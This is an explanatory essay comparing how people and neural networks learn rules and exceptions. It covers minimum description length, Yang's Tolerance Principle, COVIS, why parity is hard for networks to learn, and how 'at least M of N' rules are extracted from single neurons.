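To fit the data, researchers using RULEX adjust how accurate an imperfect rule must be. They can also calculate a limit from the drawbacks of having a rule, but the result depends on which drawback they count.

Take storage first. Recording which of 1,000 known items belong to a category costs one bit per item, or 1,000 bits. Alternatively, one can write down a 50-bit rule and name the exceptions. Picking out one item among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so *k* exceptions bring the total to

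50 + 10*k*

which is cheaper than the full list up to about 95 exceptions. This is the two-part code of the MDL principle, with the rule as the model. A longer rule leaves less room. At 500 bits, it stops paying after about 50 exceptions.

The limit on exceptions also depends on the code. The order of the exceptions doesn't matter, so a code can save bits by specifying them as a set, and the 50-bit rule then still shortens the description at around 360 exceptions. The description without a rule can also be shorter. If only 100 of the 1,000 items belong to the category, specifying them as a set takes about 470 bits, and the 50-bit rule with exceptions at 10 bits each shortens the description only up to 42 exceptions. This case is more realistic for a feature in a neural network, since many features are inactive on most inputs.

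For the nine rockets, listing the labels takes 9 bits, and a rule with its two exceptions takes about 9.3. The rule itself takes 3 bits (two to choose among four properties and one to say which form means A), and each exception takes about 3.2. With codes this short, a different arbitrary coding choice could easily change which description is shorter, so the near tie is weak evidence about why the students split.

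The linguist Charles Yang counts time instead of storage. In *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016), Yang asks when a child should treat a pattern such as the English "-ed" as a general rule. On Yang's account, a speaker looking for the past tense of a verb goes through the irregular verbs one at a time, the most common first, and applies the rule only after reaching the end of the list. So every exception delays every regular verb. A speaker with no rule would keep all *N* verbs in one list, again with the most common first. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Under this law, searching the full list takes about *N*/ln *N* steps on average. With a rule and *e* exceptions, a regular verb takes *e* steps. As long as exceptions are a small share of all verbs, the rule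 is therefore faster if

*e* < *N*/ln *N*

and this is the Tolerance Principle. For 100 verbs the limit is 21 exceptions. (Without the simplification it comes to about 23.) A child who knows 120 irregular verbs would need to know about 800 verbs altogether before "-ed" was worth having as a rule.

The principle predicts a sharp switch. In 2016, Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport tested this with an invented language and found the switch in children but not in adults. The children learned nine nouns, for which the limit is just over four exceptions. When five nouns took the regular plural marker and four were exceptions, the children put the marker on new nouns almost every time. When three were regular and six were exceptions, they mostly didn't.

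| Number of items | Most exceptions, by Yang's time limit | Most exceptions, by storage with a 50-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 144 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 1,085 | 748 |

For very large *N* the storage limit approaches *N*/log₂ *N*, which is 69% of Yang's limit, but the logarithms in the two limits have different sources. The one in the storage limit comes from the number of bits needed to name an item, and the one in Yang's comes from Zipf's law. If all words were equally common, Yang's reasoning would favour the rule however many exceptions it had, while the storage limit would not change. The length of the rule affects only the storage limit. The Tolerance Principle allows a three-page rule as many exceptions as a three-word rule. If Yang is right about children, description length leaves out the quantity that determines whether they adopt a rule.

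### Boundaries that people cannot put into words

Some categories have no exceptions, yet people still can't say what the rule is. *A Neuropsychological Theory of Multiple Systems in Category Learning* (Ashby, Alfonso-Reese and colleagues, 1998) explains this with a theory called COVIS, in which a verbal system and an implicit system in the brain compete.

*Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Valentin, 2017) describes a verbal system and an implicit one. In the verbal system, a person holds one candidate rule in working memory, tests it, and switches to another when feedback shows it is wrong. The implicit system involves the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. There, a burst of dopamine after a correct answer strengthens the connections that were just active, and over many trials this ties a particular look to a particular response. Both systems learn at once,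 but the verbal system controls responses as long as its rules work.

The standard test uses striped discs that vary in the width and tilt of their stripes. In the rule-based version, narrow stripes mean A, wide stripes mean B, and tilt is irrelevant. In the other version, called information integration, the experimenters rotate the boundary between A and B by 45 degrees, along with the points on either side, so the category depends on both width and tilt. The two versions are equally hard for any standard statistical method that sorts points into clusters, but people learn the rule-based version much faster.

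COVIS also predicts what disrupts each kind of learning. The dopamine signal has to arrive soon after the response, and delaying feedback by as little as 2.5 seconds harms learning of the diagonal boundary. Delays of 10 seconds don't affect rule-based learning, presumably because people can keep a rule in mind while they wait. Giving people something else to hold in working memory harms rule-based learning more.

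Other psychologists think the diagonal task is simply more complex. Ashby and Valentin reply that pigeons learn both versions at the same rate, although an inherently more complex task should be even harder for a simpler animal. Macaques and capuchin monkeys, like people, learn the rule-based version faster, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on language.

The pigeon results are good evidence against inherent complexity as the explanation, but description length depends on the language. The vertical boundary is shorter to state in a language with separate words for width and tilt, while the diagonal boundary is shorter in a language whose basic terms are the two diagonals. People and monkeys might have the first kind of language and pigeons neither, in which case complexity would still explain the results.

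Even in the language of width and tilt, though, the diagonal boundary has a short formula, such as "width plus twice the tilt is more than 5", which is only a few symbols longer than the simple rule. But nobody can add stripe width to tilt by eye. A neuron in a network computes this kind of sum, so one with only two inputs can have a very short exact description and still compute something that a person learns only by feel.

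Psychologists still dispute whether there are two systems. Nosofsky and Kruschke argued that ALCOVE, which has a single system, can explain one of the main results supporting COVIS, in which people learned categories while doing a second task. Ashby and Ell replied that the only versions of ALCOVE that fit people's accuracy mispredict other parts of the same experiment. COVIS, like its rivals, predicts that people can switch effortlessly between the two systems from one trial to the next, but in one study that Ashby and Valentin cite, only 2 of 53 people showed any sign of doing so. In another, with more cues, 51 of 123 did switch.

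### Practice and the number of steps

The way a person handles a pattern can change while the pattern and its rule stay the same. Children first add 6 and 3 by counting, and later they remember the answer. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) uses this as the model for how any skill becomes automatic. Logan assumes that each time people attend to an item, they store a separate memory of it and retrieve the memories they stored before. The procedure and the stored memories then race, and the first to finish supplies the answer. The procedure doesn't get any faster, but the quickest memory tends to finish sooner as more memories are added, until eventually memory supplies the answer every time.

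This leads to a precise prediction. After *N* rounds of practice, the time to respond should be

*a* + *bN*⁻ᶜ

where *a* is the fastest possible time, *b* is how much there is to gain, and *c* is the rate of learning. Large gains come early and small ones later. The spread of response times should shrink with the same exponent *c*. And since people store answers to particular items, practice should help little with new ones.

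Rickard tested Logan's theory with made-up arithmetic. People had switched entirely to memory by about the 60th time they saw a problem, and what they learned was highly specific to the problems they had practised, much as Logan expected. But the formula fitted the response times only when Rickard analysed trials solved with the procedure separately from trials solved from memory, which counts against Logan's version of the race. The shift to memory itself isn't in much doubt. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) count people's advantage on repeated problems among the most compelling evidence for a move from rules to remembered examples.

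So memory may replace a short rule simply because the same few items keep coming up. Description length could still matter if it included the number of items, since a list of twelve sums takes much less space to store than a list of all possible sums. But Rickard's participants already had a working procedure, so also storing the answers made them faster without reducing how much they had to store.

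For some visual patterns, people can neither recall the answer, because each picture is new, nor see it at a glance. One example is whether a dot lies inside or outside a long, winding closed curve. In the 1980s, Shimon Ullman proposed that people answer such questions with visual routines, which are short sequences of basic operations. *The Design and Control of Visual Routines* (Romanycia, 1987) summarises the theory as two phases. The visual system first processes the whole image in parallel to map its simple properties, then applies the routines step by step. Ullman's suggested operations include moving the focus, jumping to the odd one out, tracing a boundary, marking a place, and spreading activation outwards until it meets a line. For the dot and the curve, one could spread activation from the dot. If it reaches the edge of the picture, the dot is outside.

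The theory predicts that people take longer when a routine requires more work. In 1986, Pierre Jolicoeur, Ullman and Marilynn Mackay asked people whether two marks lay on the same curve. People took longer when the marks were further apart along the curve, even when the straight-line distance between them was the same.

A very short rule also decides whether the dot is inside or outside the curve. The dot is inside if a straight line from it to the edge of the picture crosses the curve an odd number of times. This is parity again, and the rule is the same length for a tangled curve as for a circle, though the counting takes longer. If Ullman is right, what people can see at a glance depends on how many steps a rule takes to run, and the rule's length is a poor guide to the number of steps.

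### Short descriptions that people see at a glance

There is good evidence that people recognise a square by using something like a list of properties, even if they don't feel that they are checking conditions. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021), Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed people six four-sided figures and asked them to find the odd one out. Five were the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and one had a corner out of place. Across eleven shapes, from a square to a completely irregular figure, people did better the more regular the shape was. This held for French adults, kindergarten children, and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling.

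Baboons learned to find the odd one out too, but regularity made no difference to them. A neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs predicted the baboons' errors well, but it couldn't account for the human results. To explain those, the researchers needed a symbolic model that describes each shape by its right angles, parallel sides, equal sides and equal angles. A square is easy under this model because it has many of these regularities.

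Two other studies also support symbolic models over visual likeness. In Lake and Piantadosi's *People infer recursive visual concepts from just a few examples* (2019), people saw one or a few stages of a branching figure that grows by repeatedly applying the same drawing instruction to its own parts, then chose the next stage from six options. Their choices broadly matched a model that searches for a short program that could have drawn the figures, but didn't match likeness measured by a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. In Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi's *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction* (2017), people saw three objects built to a scheme such as "the two outer parts are the same and the middle one is different", then chose which of 24 others belonged. A model that searches for programs again did better than two exemplar models, one of which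 used features from an image network.

Lake and Piantadosi admit that their model has an unfair advantage, because it starts with the exact language they used to write the figures. Overlan and colleagues found a hint about the language people use. To state "the outer parts are the same", a program has to store the first part under a name and reuse it later. Naming something makes a program longer, but it didn't seem to make a rule more complex for people.

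In *Rational arbitration between statistics and rules in human sequence processing* (2022), Maheu, Meyniel and Dehaene studied how people choose between rules and looser regularities. People listened to long sequences of two sounds that began at random. Some sequences later switched to a fixed repeating pattern, and others to a bias, such as changing sound more often than chance would produce. Throughout, people moved a finger inside a triangle whose corners stood for "random", "biased" and "patterned". They detected a bias gradually but a repeating pattern abruptly. A model that weighs the probabilities of the three explanations behaved in the same way.

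This theory is the closest to the MDL principle because probabilities can be turned into bits. An explanation with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so the most probable explanation also has the shortest two-part code. The code lengths show why patterns should be detected so suddenly. A random sound takes 1 bit, but once someone knows the repeating pattern, each further sound takes none. Ten sounds therefore save 10 bits, and the odds in favour of the pattern rise about a thousandfold. If the sound merely changes 80% of the time, each one takes 0.72 bits, so saving 10 bits requires about 36 sounds. Such a bias is not quite the same as likeness to stored examples, but both are matters of degree, and the calculation shows that a learner guided by description length could still choose something other than a strict rule.

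### Counting the attributes of a picture

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Generalization*, tried to measure description length for ordinary pictures, and their conclusion looks like the reverse of the simple hypothesis. In their examples, one attribute, roundness, is enough to describe a ball, while a canteen takes several, such as tables, chairs and serving windows. A dog would take so many that people give up describing it and say that it looks like a dog. Shi and colleagues treat this dog-like look as a single attribute, an "icon", so the dog's description is as short as the ball's. They expect people to recognise the ball and the dog by similarity, and to use rules for the canteen because its description is longer.

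To test this, they trained image classifiers on six collections of pictures. Their "attributes" are the 512 or 2,048 features in the layer just before a classifier's final output. For each attribute and each concept, they calculated how representative the attribute is:

log [ P(attribute given this concept) / Σ P(other concept) × P(attribute given other concept) ]

Each attribute gets a score for a concept, which is high if the attribute is common for that concept and rare for the others. The test started with only the most representative attribute, removed the effect of the rest, and checked whether the classifier could still tell the concept apart. It then added the other attributes one at a time. The description length of a concept is the smallest number of attributes the classifier needs to tell it apart. In practice, this was taken as the point where another attribute brought the largest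 gain in accuracy. Visual complexity was measured separately as the entropy of a concept's images, which is roughly how unpredictable they are.

Shi and colleagues also tested how well each network's features support two kinds of generalisation. The similarity test checked whether the features ranked 305 pairs of concepts by similarity in the same order as people did. The rule test had 24 analogies, such as "blue cube is to red cube as blue cylinder is to red cylinder". They solved each analogy by arithmetic on the features, in this case subtracting the blue cube from the red cube, adding the blue cylinder and finding the closest match. The table gives both scores as percentages for the four collections they tested this way. The attribute counts assume that the published values are natural logarithms.

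| Pictures, from visually simplest to most complex | Log of attribute count | Attributes needed | Rule score | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO parts | 0.10 | 1 | 7.8 | 17.1 |
| Flat geometric shapes | 2.91 | 18 | 46.7 | 15.8 |
| Computer-drawn solids (ACRE) | 3.08 | 22 | 99.5 | 10.2 |
| Animals (AwA) | 5.08 | 161 | | |
| Places | 2.74 | 15 | | |
| Photographs of many things (ImageNet) | 1.28 | 4 | 79.1 | 33.2 |

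The attribute count rises with visual complexity up to the animals, then falls. Shi and colleagues fitted a line to each side of the peak and found both slopes clearly different from zero (1.10 and −2.57). As the count rises, the rule score tends to increase (*r* = 0.68) and the similarity score tends to decrease (*r* = −0.48).

The evidence for a shift towards rules is much weaker than it sounds. Shi and colleagues call both correlations statistically significant, but they treat runs with different random seeds as independent when the runs cover only four collections. With four independent points, correlations this strong would occur by chance about 32% and 52% of the time. The four collections also exclude the animals, which have by far the highest count. ImageNet needs only 4 attributes, yet it scores higher on the rule test than the geometric shapes, which need 18.

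The choice of test pictures may explain the rest. The network trained on ACRE did best on the rule test, which used coloured solids in the style of ACRE, and the network trained on ImageNet did best on the similarity test, which used ImageNet pictures. Shi and colleagues reply that the networks learned to name categories, which is a different task from either test. That is true, but a network will usually have better features for the kind of picture it has seen. They also did not test whether people use rules for canteens and similarity for dogs. They used people's judgements to check the pictures and supply correct answers for the networks.

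Even if the shift is real, it contradicts the simple hypothesis only if an attribute count is a fair measure of description length, which there is good reason to doubt. The count treats all attributes the same, however complicated they are. Identifying one attribute among 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a canteen with three attributes takes 33 bits and a dog with one takes 11. But someone without the network would also need to know what a dog-like look is, and explaining that in terms of edges and colours could take thousands of bits. An attribute such as "table" also needs explaining, but many concepts can share that explanation. An icon scores as representative precisely because other concepts don't use it, so nearly all of its explanation counts towards the dog's description. Including it makes the dog's description long again and removes the conflict with the simple hypothesis.

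The attribute count also depends on what else is in the collection, because it measures how many attributes are needed to tell a concept from the others. The animal pictures show pandas, foxes and elephants, the kind of thing that is supposed to have an icon, yet they need about 161 attributes on average. The average is about 4 in ImageNet, which also contains many animals. This fortyfold difference probably doesn't mean that animals are simpler to describe when they are mixed with photographs of other things.

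The attribute count measures whether a network already has a dedicated feature for a concept. It can't distinguish between the features themselves, because a single neuron always has a count of one, whether it responds to the colour blue or to the faces of dogs.

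## Do neural networks learn patterns with short descriptions first?

A network can only have features for patterns it learned in training. When several patterns in the data would each help to give the right answer, networks tend to learn the simple ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. The standard example is a network that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. Most photographs of water birds have water in the background, so the network can do well by using the background and ignoring the bird, but it then misclassifies a duck on a lawn.

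Even if networks learn simple patterns first, researchers may not be able to find short descriptions by watching what a network learns early, because "simple" doesn't always mean "has a short description". Paren (2026) notes in *Sometimes less is more* that the word has many definitions. Some researchers call a pattern simple if a few straight cuts through the data separate the two classes, others if a network with few parameters can learn it, and others if a short program can compute it (low Kolmogorov complexity). Paren expects such measures to agree for most patterns, because all of them relate to how much information it takes to describe a function. The measures differ for parity, which has a very short program but is notoriously hard for networks to learn.

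"First" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a network needs fewer examples to learn one pattern than another, or that it needs fewer training steps on the same examples.

### When a longer description pays off

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the bias with the MDL principle. They treat a network trained on *N* labelled examples as if it were the model *p* that minimises

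L(*p*) + *N* × (excess bits per example)

This is the two-part code without the bits that any model would need because of randomness in the labels. The excess is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label with the model's predictions instead of the true probabilities. On a graph of total length against *N*, each model is a straight line that starts at L(*p*) and rises by the model's excess with each example.

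Suppose a cheap, inaccurate feature has description length L₁ and excess *e*₁, and a costly, accurate one has L₂ and *e*₂. The two lines cross where L₁ + *Ne*₁ = L₂ + *Ne*₂, which gives

*N*\* = (L₂ − L₁) / (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

With fewer examples than *N*\*, the cheap feature gives the shorter total. With more, the accurate one does.

Suppose that describing "water in the background" takes 40 bits and describing the shape of a water bird takes 2,000. The shape is always right, so its excess is zero and its total stays at 2,000 bits. The background is right for 75% of the photographs, and encoding labels with a predictor that is right 75% of the time takes 0.81 bits each. The background's total is therefore about 850 bits with 1,000 photographs, which is less than the shape's, and about 8,150 with 10,000, which is more. The two totals are equal at 1,960 / 0.81, or about 2,400 photographs. If the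 background were right 95% of the time, they would be equal at about 6,800. If it were always right, its total would stay at 40 bits, and no amount of data would make the network use the bird's shape.

On this account, networks use features with short descriptions first. As the data grow, they keep these features only while the resulting errors add little to the total description length. With enough data, they use the most accurate feature, however long its description is.

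### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, each colored red or green. The network had to decide whether a digit was 5 or higher. The images came from two environments. Red went with the high digits in one environment, and green did in the other.

In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the shape of the digit was always right. In another, the environments were equally common, which made colour alone useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time, and added a watermark to the last column of pixels in each image, using one of 50 random patterns assigned to its environment. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use the colour to get every label right.

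To predict the crossovers, the researchers estimated L(*p*) for each feature by prequential coding, in batches instead of item by item. They shuffled everything in the images except one feature, trained new networks on larger and larger sets, and measured each network's loss in bits on the next batch. L(*p*) is the total loss across the batches minus the loss the fully trained network would have had on them. With invented numbers again, suppose the loss is 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.6 for the next 900, and 0.2 from then on. The feature's estimated description length is the excess loss, 100 × 0.8 + 900 × 0.4 = 440 bits.

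The researchers then trained networks on the full images and shuffled one feature at a time to see how much accuracy fell. With few images the networks relied on colour, and with more they relied on shape. In the watermark experiment they moved from shape to watermarks. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed crossovers correlated at 0.976. As the formula predicts, the networks switched after fewer images when colour was noisier, and after more images when the set of watermarks was larger. The switch was more gradual than predicted, probably because a real network can use a bit of both features, while each theoretical model uses only one.

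The researchers measured description length by training the same kind of network, so the estimated lengths are in the network's own description language, and a "short" feature is by definition one that the network learns from few examples. The result that networks learn short features first is therefore close to a tautology. The more substantive finding is that learning curves for separate features predict when a network given both will switch from one to the other.

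The experiments used small networks and simple images, and Marty and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving. With limited training, more data can have the opposite effect. Paren trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on parities of half the input bits. A larger transformer with 240,000 examples and 20,000 training steps did worse than a smaller one with 8,000 examples and 10,000 steps. It was also inaccurate on its own training examples, so it hadn't learned them yet. Older-style networks made only of MLP layers improved steadily with more data and did better on long parities, while the transformers did better with noisy labels. The two kinds of network differed in size and training settings, so the comparison is rough, but which features are easy to learn seems to depend on the architecture.

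### Formula length and learning speed

In *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) avoided the circularity by measuring description length without a network. Four yes-or-no properties give 16 possible objects and 65,536 possible categories. They trained 25 small networks on each category, about 1.6 million in all, and measured the category's difficulty by the average loss over all of training. They also found the shortest formula for each category in 358 description languages, each with a different set of logical operators.

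In every language, categories with longer formulas were harder for the networks to learn, but the rank correlation ranged from weak (0.22) to strong (0.77). It depended most on whether the language had an operator for parity, either "exactly one of the two" or "both or neither". Such an operator shortens the formulas of many categories that networks learn slowly, which sharply lowers the correlation. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird had asked why a theory of human learning should leave out "or else", but for these networks, leaving it out gives a better fit.

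Languages with more operators also tended to fit better. Carcassi and Szymanik suggest that this may be because their formulas differ less in length, which produces more ties. Some of the correlation may also come from category size, since a category with only one member has a short formula and a network can be right about most objects by always answering no. Because there are only 16 objects, the experiment measures how fast networks fit a category, not whether they apply it correctly to new objects.

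### Counting early, parity late

Networks that generate images provide the clearest evidence that networks and people have different description languages. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained diffusion models on black-and-white images of 36 pixels. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise step by step. In most experiments, each image was divided into groups of pixels, each with an even number of dark ones. In others, exactly *K* of the 36 pixels were dark.

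The researchers generated images throughout training and recorded the step at which over 90% of the images obeyed the rule and the step at which over 10% were copies of training images.

| Rule | Steps until over 90% of images obey it |
|---|---|
| Even number of dark pixels in each group of 2 | about 1,000 |
| The same for groups of 3 | about 10,000 |
| The same for groups of 4 | about 100,000 |
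| The same for groups of 6 | learned in some runs only |
| The same for groups of 9 or more | not learned in 1,000,000 |
| Exactly *K* dark pixels out of 36 | similar to groups of 2 or 3 |

All these rules are about equally long in English. "Each group of nine has an even number of dark pixels" is about as long as the same sentence with "two" in place of "nine", but even the largest model didn't learn the rule for groups of nine, and neither did any other.

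Description length in a language of ANDs and ORs doesn't explain the order of learning either. Evenness in a group of four takes eight terms of four literals. "Exactly 18 of 36" takes more than nine billion terms because, as with parity, each allowed image needs its own term. Networks still learn the count much faster than evenness.

Wang and colleagues think that what matters is how many inputs have to be multiplied together. If a light pixel is +1 and a dark one is −1, the product of a group is +1 when the number of dark pixels is even. Checking the parity of nine pixels therefore means multiplying nine values, while checking a count only requires adding them and comparing the sum with a target. Parity thus has a longer description than counting in a language built on sums. The researchers chose one formula for each rule, and a different choice might change the ranking, but their explanation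 is consistent with what theorists know about parity.

The time until the models began copying hardly depended on the rule. It grew with the number of training images, *N*, roughly as 35*N*^1.14 steps, or about 460,000 steps for 4,096 images. A model can therefore start copying before it learns a difficult rule. This happened with the rule for groups of six when there were 1,024 or 2,048 images, and the models never learned it. With 4,096 or more images, they did. Transformers that generate pixels one at a time showed the same pattern, though they both learned and copied sooner.

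A model whose images follow a rule may not represent the rule itself. If the rule is that every group of three pixels has an even number of dark ones, only four patterns are valid. A set of 4,096 training images contains over 49,000 groups of three, so each valid pattern occurs about 12,000 times. A model could store the four patterns and combine them freely without representing evenness. Wang and colleagues found that for groups of up to 12 pixels, most of the valid groups the models produced had occurred in training, and the new images were mostly new combinations of these groups.

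### Why parity is so hard to learn

Parity is hard to learn because knowing part of the rule doesn't help. If nine pixels are each dark or light at random, someone who has seen eight of them can still only guess whether the number of dark ones is even. Training makes small adjustments towards whatever correlates with the right answer, and no set of fewer than nine pixels does. In a counting task, by contrast, every pixel gives some information about the answer.

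Theorists make this precise with statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, never individual examples. Training is similar in that it averages its adjustments over many examples. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, any statistical-query algorithm that can learn every parity needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers. If *k* of the *d* inputs matter, the number of queries grows at least as fast as *d*ᵏ, according to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025). For ordinary networks, researchers conjecture that the number of training steps grows at least as fast as *d*ᵏ⁻¹, and have proved it under some assumptions.

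The description grows far more slowly than this lower bound on training steps. With 1,000 inputs, each additional input that matters adds less than ten bits to the description but multiplies the bound by about 1,000.

The networks have the capacity to compute parity. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a type of tree-shaped network that can compactly represent the parity of any number of inputs. During training, some path to a lower error always exists, but from a half-learned parity, that path can start out so flat that training makes almost no progress.

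Other methods can learn parity easily when the labels contain no errors, so the difficulty isn't a property of the pattern alone. Each example gives an equation about which inputs matter, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 1,000 inputs, slightly more than 1,000 random examples are usually enough to identify the inputs that matter, and a computer can solve the equations quickly.

Even details of the training procedure make a difference. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained small networks on parities of 1 to 20 noisy inputs, using three optimisers (methods for adjusting the weights). The networks did well with all three up to eight inputs. At ten, they reached 85%, 78% and 75% accuracy. From 13 on, they were close to guessing, although an ideal predictor would still have been right over 90% of the time. In another task, they stopped the network from adjusting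 the weights on irrelevant inputs, and accuracy on the hardest cases rose from about 50% to about 70%, though the rule was the same.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

People and neural networks often learn a simple rule before its exceptions. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, used Shepard's type V task, in which one property classifies six of the eight objects and the other two are exceptions. They gave each network the same sequence of 240 objects as one of the human participants. When rule objects and exceptions came in random order, the typical network reached 60% accuracy on the rule objects after 48 trials and on the exceptions after 144. Early on, all 63 networks did worse than chance on the exceptions because they applied the rule to them. People's accuracy on the exceptions also started below chance, at 44%. The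 researchers had tuned the networks to match people's accuracy, so the close match between their learning curves isn't independent evidence.

Rubruck and colleagues varied what people had learned beforehand, though they didn't measure formula length. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first practised either a rule about one property or an exclusive-or of two, then learned type V. Introducing the exceptions gradually raised the share who learned the rule with its exceptions from 42% to 79% after practice with one property, and from 51% to 73% after practice with exclusive-or. The formula for type V was the same throughout, so its length can't explain the difference. Marty and colleagues similarly suggest that training a network on other data first shortens the description of features the network can build on.

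A network can learn a rule and still memorise exceptions to it. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a learner whose training labels mostly follow a rule, while the rest are random "facts" that it has to memorise. A model with a single layer of weights has to sacrifice one for the other. Models with plenty of spare capacity can do both if they have the right balance between a linear part, which captures the rule, and a non-linear part, which stores the facts. They still learn the rule more slowly than the best possible learner. Quadrupling the data halves their error on new examples, whereas it would cut the best learner's error to a quarter.

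Farné and colleagues also tried this with real images. They labelled 4,916 photographs of cats and dogs correctly and gave 1,228 photographs of cars random labels. After training a four-layer image network, they refitted its last layer with different penalties on large weights. The version that was best at telling new cats from new dogs still reproduced the label of every car. When they used a network with random, untrained features instead, the best version for cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels.

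The 1,228 car labels are effectively coin tosses, so a complete description of what the network learned almost certainly needs about 1,228 bits for them alone. That makes the description long even if the general part of what the network learned is short. Also, "rule" here means only a pattern that carries over to new cases. In the theoretical model, the rule is a weighted sum with a random weight for every input, and in the experiment it is whatever distinguishes cats from dogs, so a person could not read and apply either one.

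### Easy for a network, hard to put into words

Textures are the best example of features that networks learn easily but people can't state as rules. Marty and colleagues give the ocean's texture in bird photographs as their example of an easily learned feature. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that image networks trained on the large ImageNet collection are biased towards texture over shape.

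An image network can describe a texture in few bits because it can detect the texture in small patches, using the same few weights everywhere in the picture. For example, a ripple detector covering seven by seven pixels in three colours would have 147 weights, which take up less than 1,200 bits at eight bits each. Like the sum of stripe width and tilt, this description is short and exact, but nobody could apply it by eye. A person would say "ripples", which, like "looks like a dog", only helps a reader who already knows the look.

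A feature that a network learns late may be hard to read, like the 100 random watermarks, or easy to state, like parity. So we can't tell from the order in which a network learns its features which ones people can read, but the order does give a hint about where to look for rules. Networks learn counts easily and large parities hardly at all, so "at least M of N" is a more promising form for a rule about a learned feature than a long chain of exclusive-ors.

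## How long a rule does it take to describe one learned feature?

A researcher can find out how long a rule a learned feature needs by allowing longer and longer rules and plotting how well each one predicts when the feature is active. If the curve rises steeply and levels off near perfect accuracy, a short rule exists. If it climbs slowly or levels off well below that, the feature may have no short rule, or the researcher may be writing the rules in the wrong language.

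### Counting rules for single neurons

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, reports that researchers have been turning neural networks into rules since 1988. They published many methods in the 1990s and fewer afterwards, until interest revived in recent years. Some methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its answers. Others start with a rule for every neuron and combine them. Towell and Shavlik used this approach in 1993 to read "at least M of N" rules off a network's weights. Researchers judged the rules by fidelity, meaning how often the rules gave the same answer as the network, and by comprehensibility, measured by counting rules and conditions.

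Combining rules across layers works badly in deep networks because the rules get too long. If the rule for each neuron uses ten neurons in the layer below, the rule for a neuron in the fourth layer, written out in full, contains 10,000 references to the inputs. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still reports logical explanations of tens or hundreds of megabytes each, compared with a few kilobytes for a rival method.

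Odense and d'Avila Garcez avoided this growth by describing one layer at a time and letting the network itself compute that layer's inputs. For each neuron, they looked for the "at least M of N" rule *R* with the lowest value of

E(*R*) + β C(*R*)

where E(*R*) is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree, C(*R*) is the rule's complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. To get C(*R*), they took the logarithm of their usual count of literals and divided it by the largest value possible for a neuron with that many inputs. Raising β step by step traces out the curve of accuracy against length.

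A neuron with 128 inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible sets of inputs. To keep the search manageable, the researchers sorted the inputs by the size of their weights and considered only sets made up of the first *N*. They tried every *N*, and every *M* up to *N*, which leaves about 8,000 rules.

The best results came from output layers, where each neuron stands for one of the network's possible answers. The table shows results for three image networks, with and without a penalty on complexity. The third column gives example rules whose complexity matches the reported average.

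| Pictures and number of inputs | Penalty | A rule of average complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 128 | none | at least 45 of 89 | 99.6% |
| | β = 0.1 | at least 4 of 8 | 98.7% |
| Clothing, 1,024 | none | at least 142 of 285 | 99.3% |
| | β = 0.1 | at least 30 of 60 | 98.8% |
| Faces, 256 | none | at least 3 of 9 | 100% |
| | β = 0.1 | at least 2 of 9 | 99.9% |

For digits, using a rule with about a tenth as many inputs lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Some rules used only 3 of the 128 inputs and were more than 99% accurate. The researchers' scale measures compactness relative to the number of inputs, so the clothing rules score as just as compact, at 0.06, though few people would call "at least 30 of 60" a compact rule. The accuracies are also less impressive given that, with ten digits, a rule that always answers "not this digit" is right about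 90% of the time.

The complexity scale also exaggerates the gap between long and short rules because it counts literals. Naming 89 inputs out of 128 takes about 110 bits and naming 8 takes about 40, so the short digit rule is roughly a third as long as the long one in a language that can express counts. When the rules are written as ORs of ANDs, their lengths differ by a factor of more than 10²⁴.

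Rules for hidden layers had a much worse trade-off between complexity and error. In the second layer of one digit network, rules with a complexity of 0.18 had an error of 6.6%, and cutting the complexity to 0.048 raised the error to 8.4%. Errors were higher in the third layer, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that more complex rules of this form could not remove them. They think each neuron in this layer has many inputs that hardly matter individually but matter a lot together.

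That is a problem for "at least M of N" rules. Suppose a neuron adds 5 for one strong input and 0.2 for each of fifty weak ones, and is active when the sum exceeds 10. It is active exactly when the strong input and at least 26 of the weak ones are on. This condition is easy to state, but no single "at least M of N" rule expresses it, because such a rule gives every input it mentions the same weight.

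The search probably isn't the main problem, at least in small networks. On data about cars, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their "at least M of N" rules with those from CORELS, a slower method that finds provably optimal rules of a more general form. At similar complexity, CORELS reached 93.4% for the first layer and 99.4% for the second, compared with 90.3% and 98.6% for their rules.

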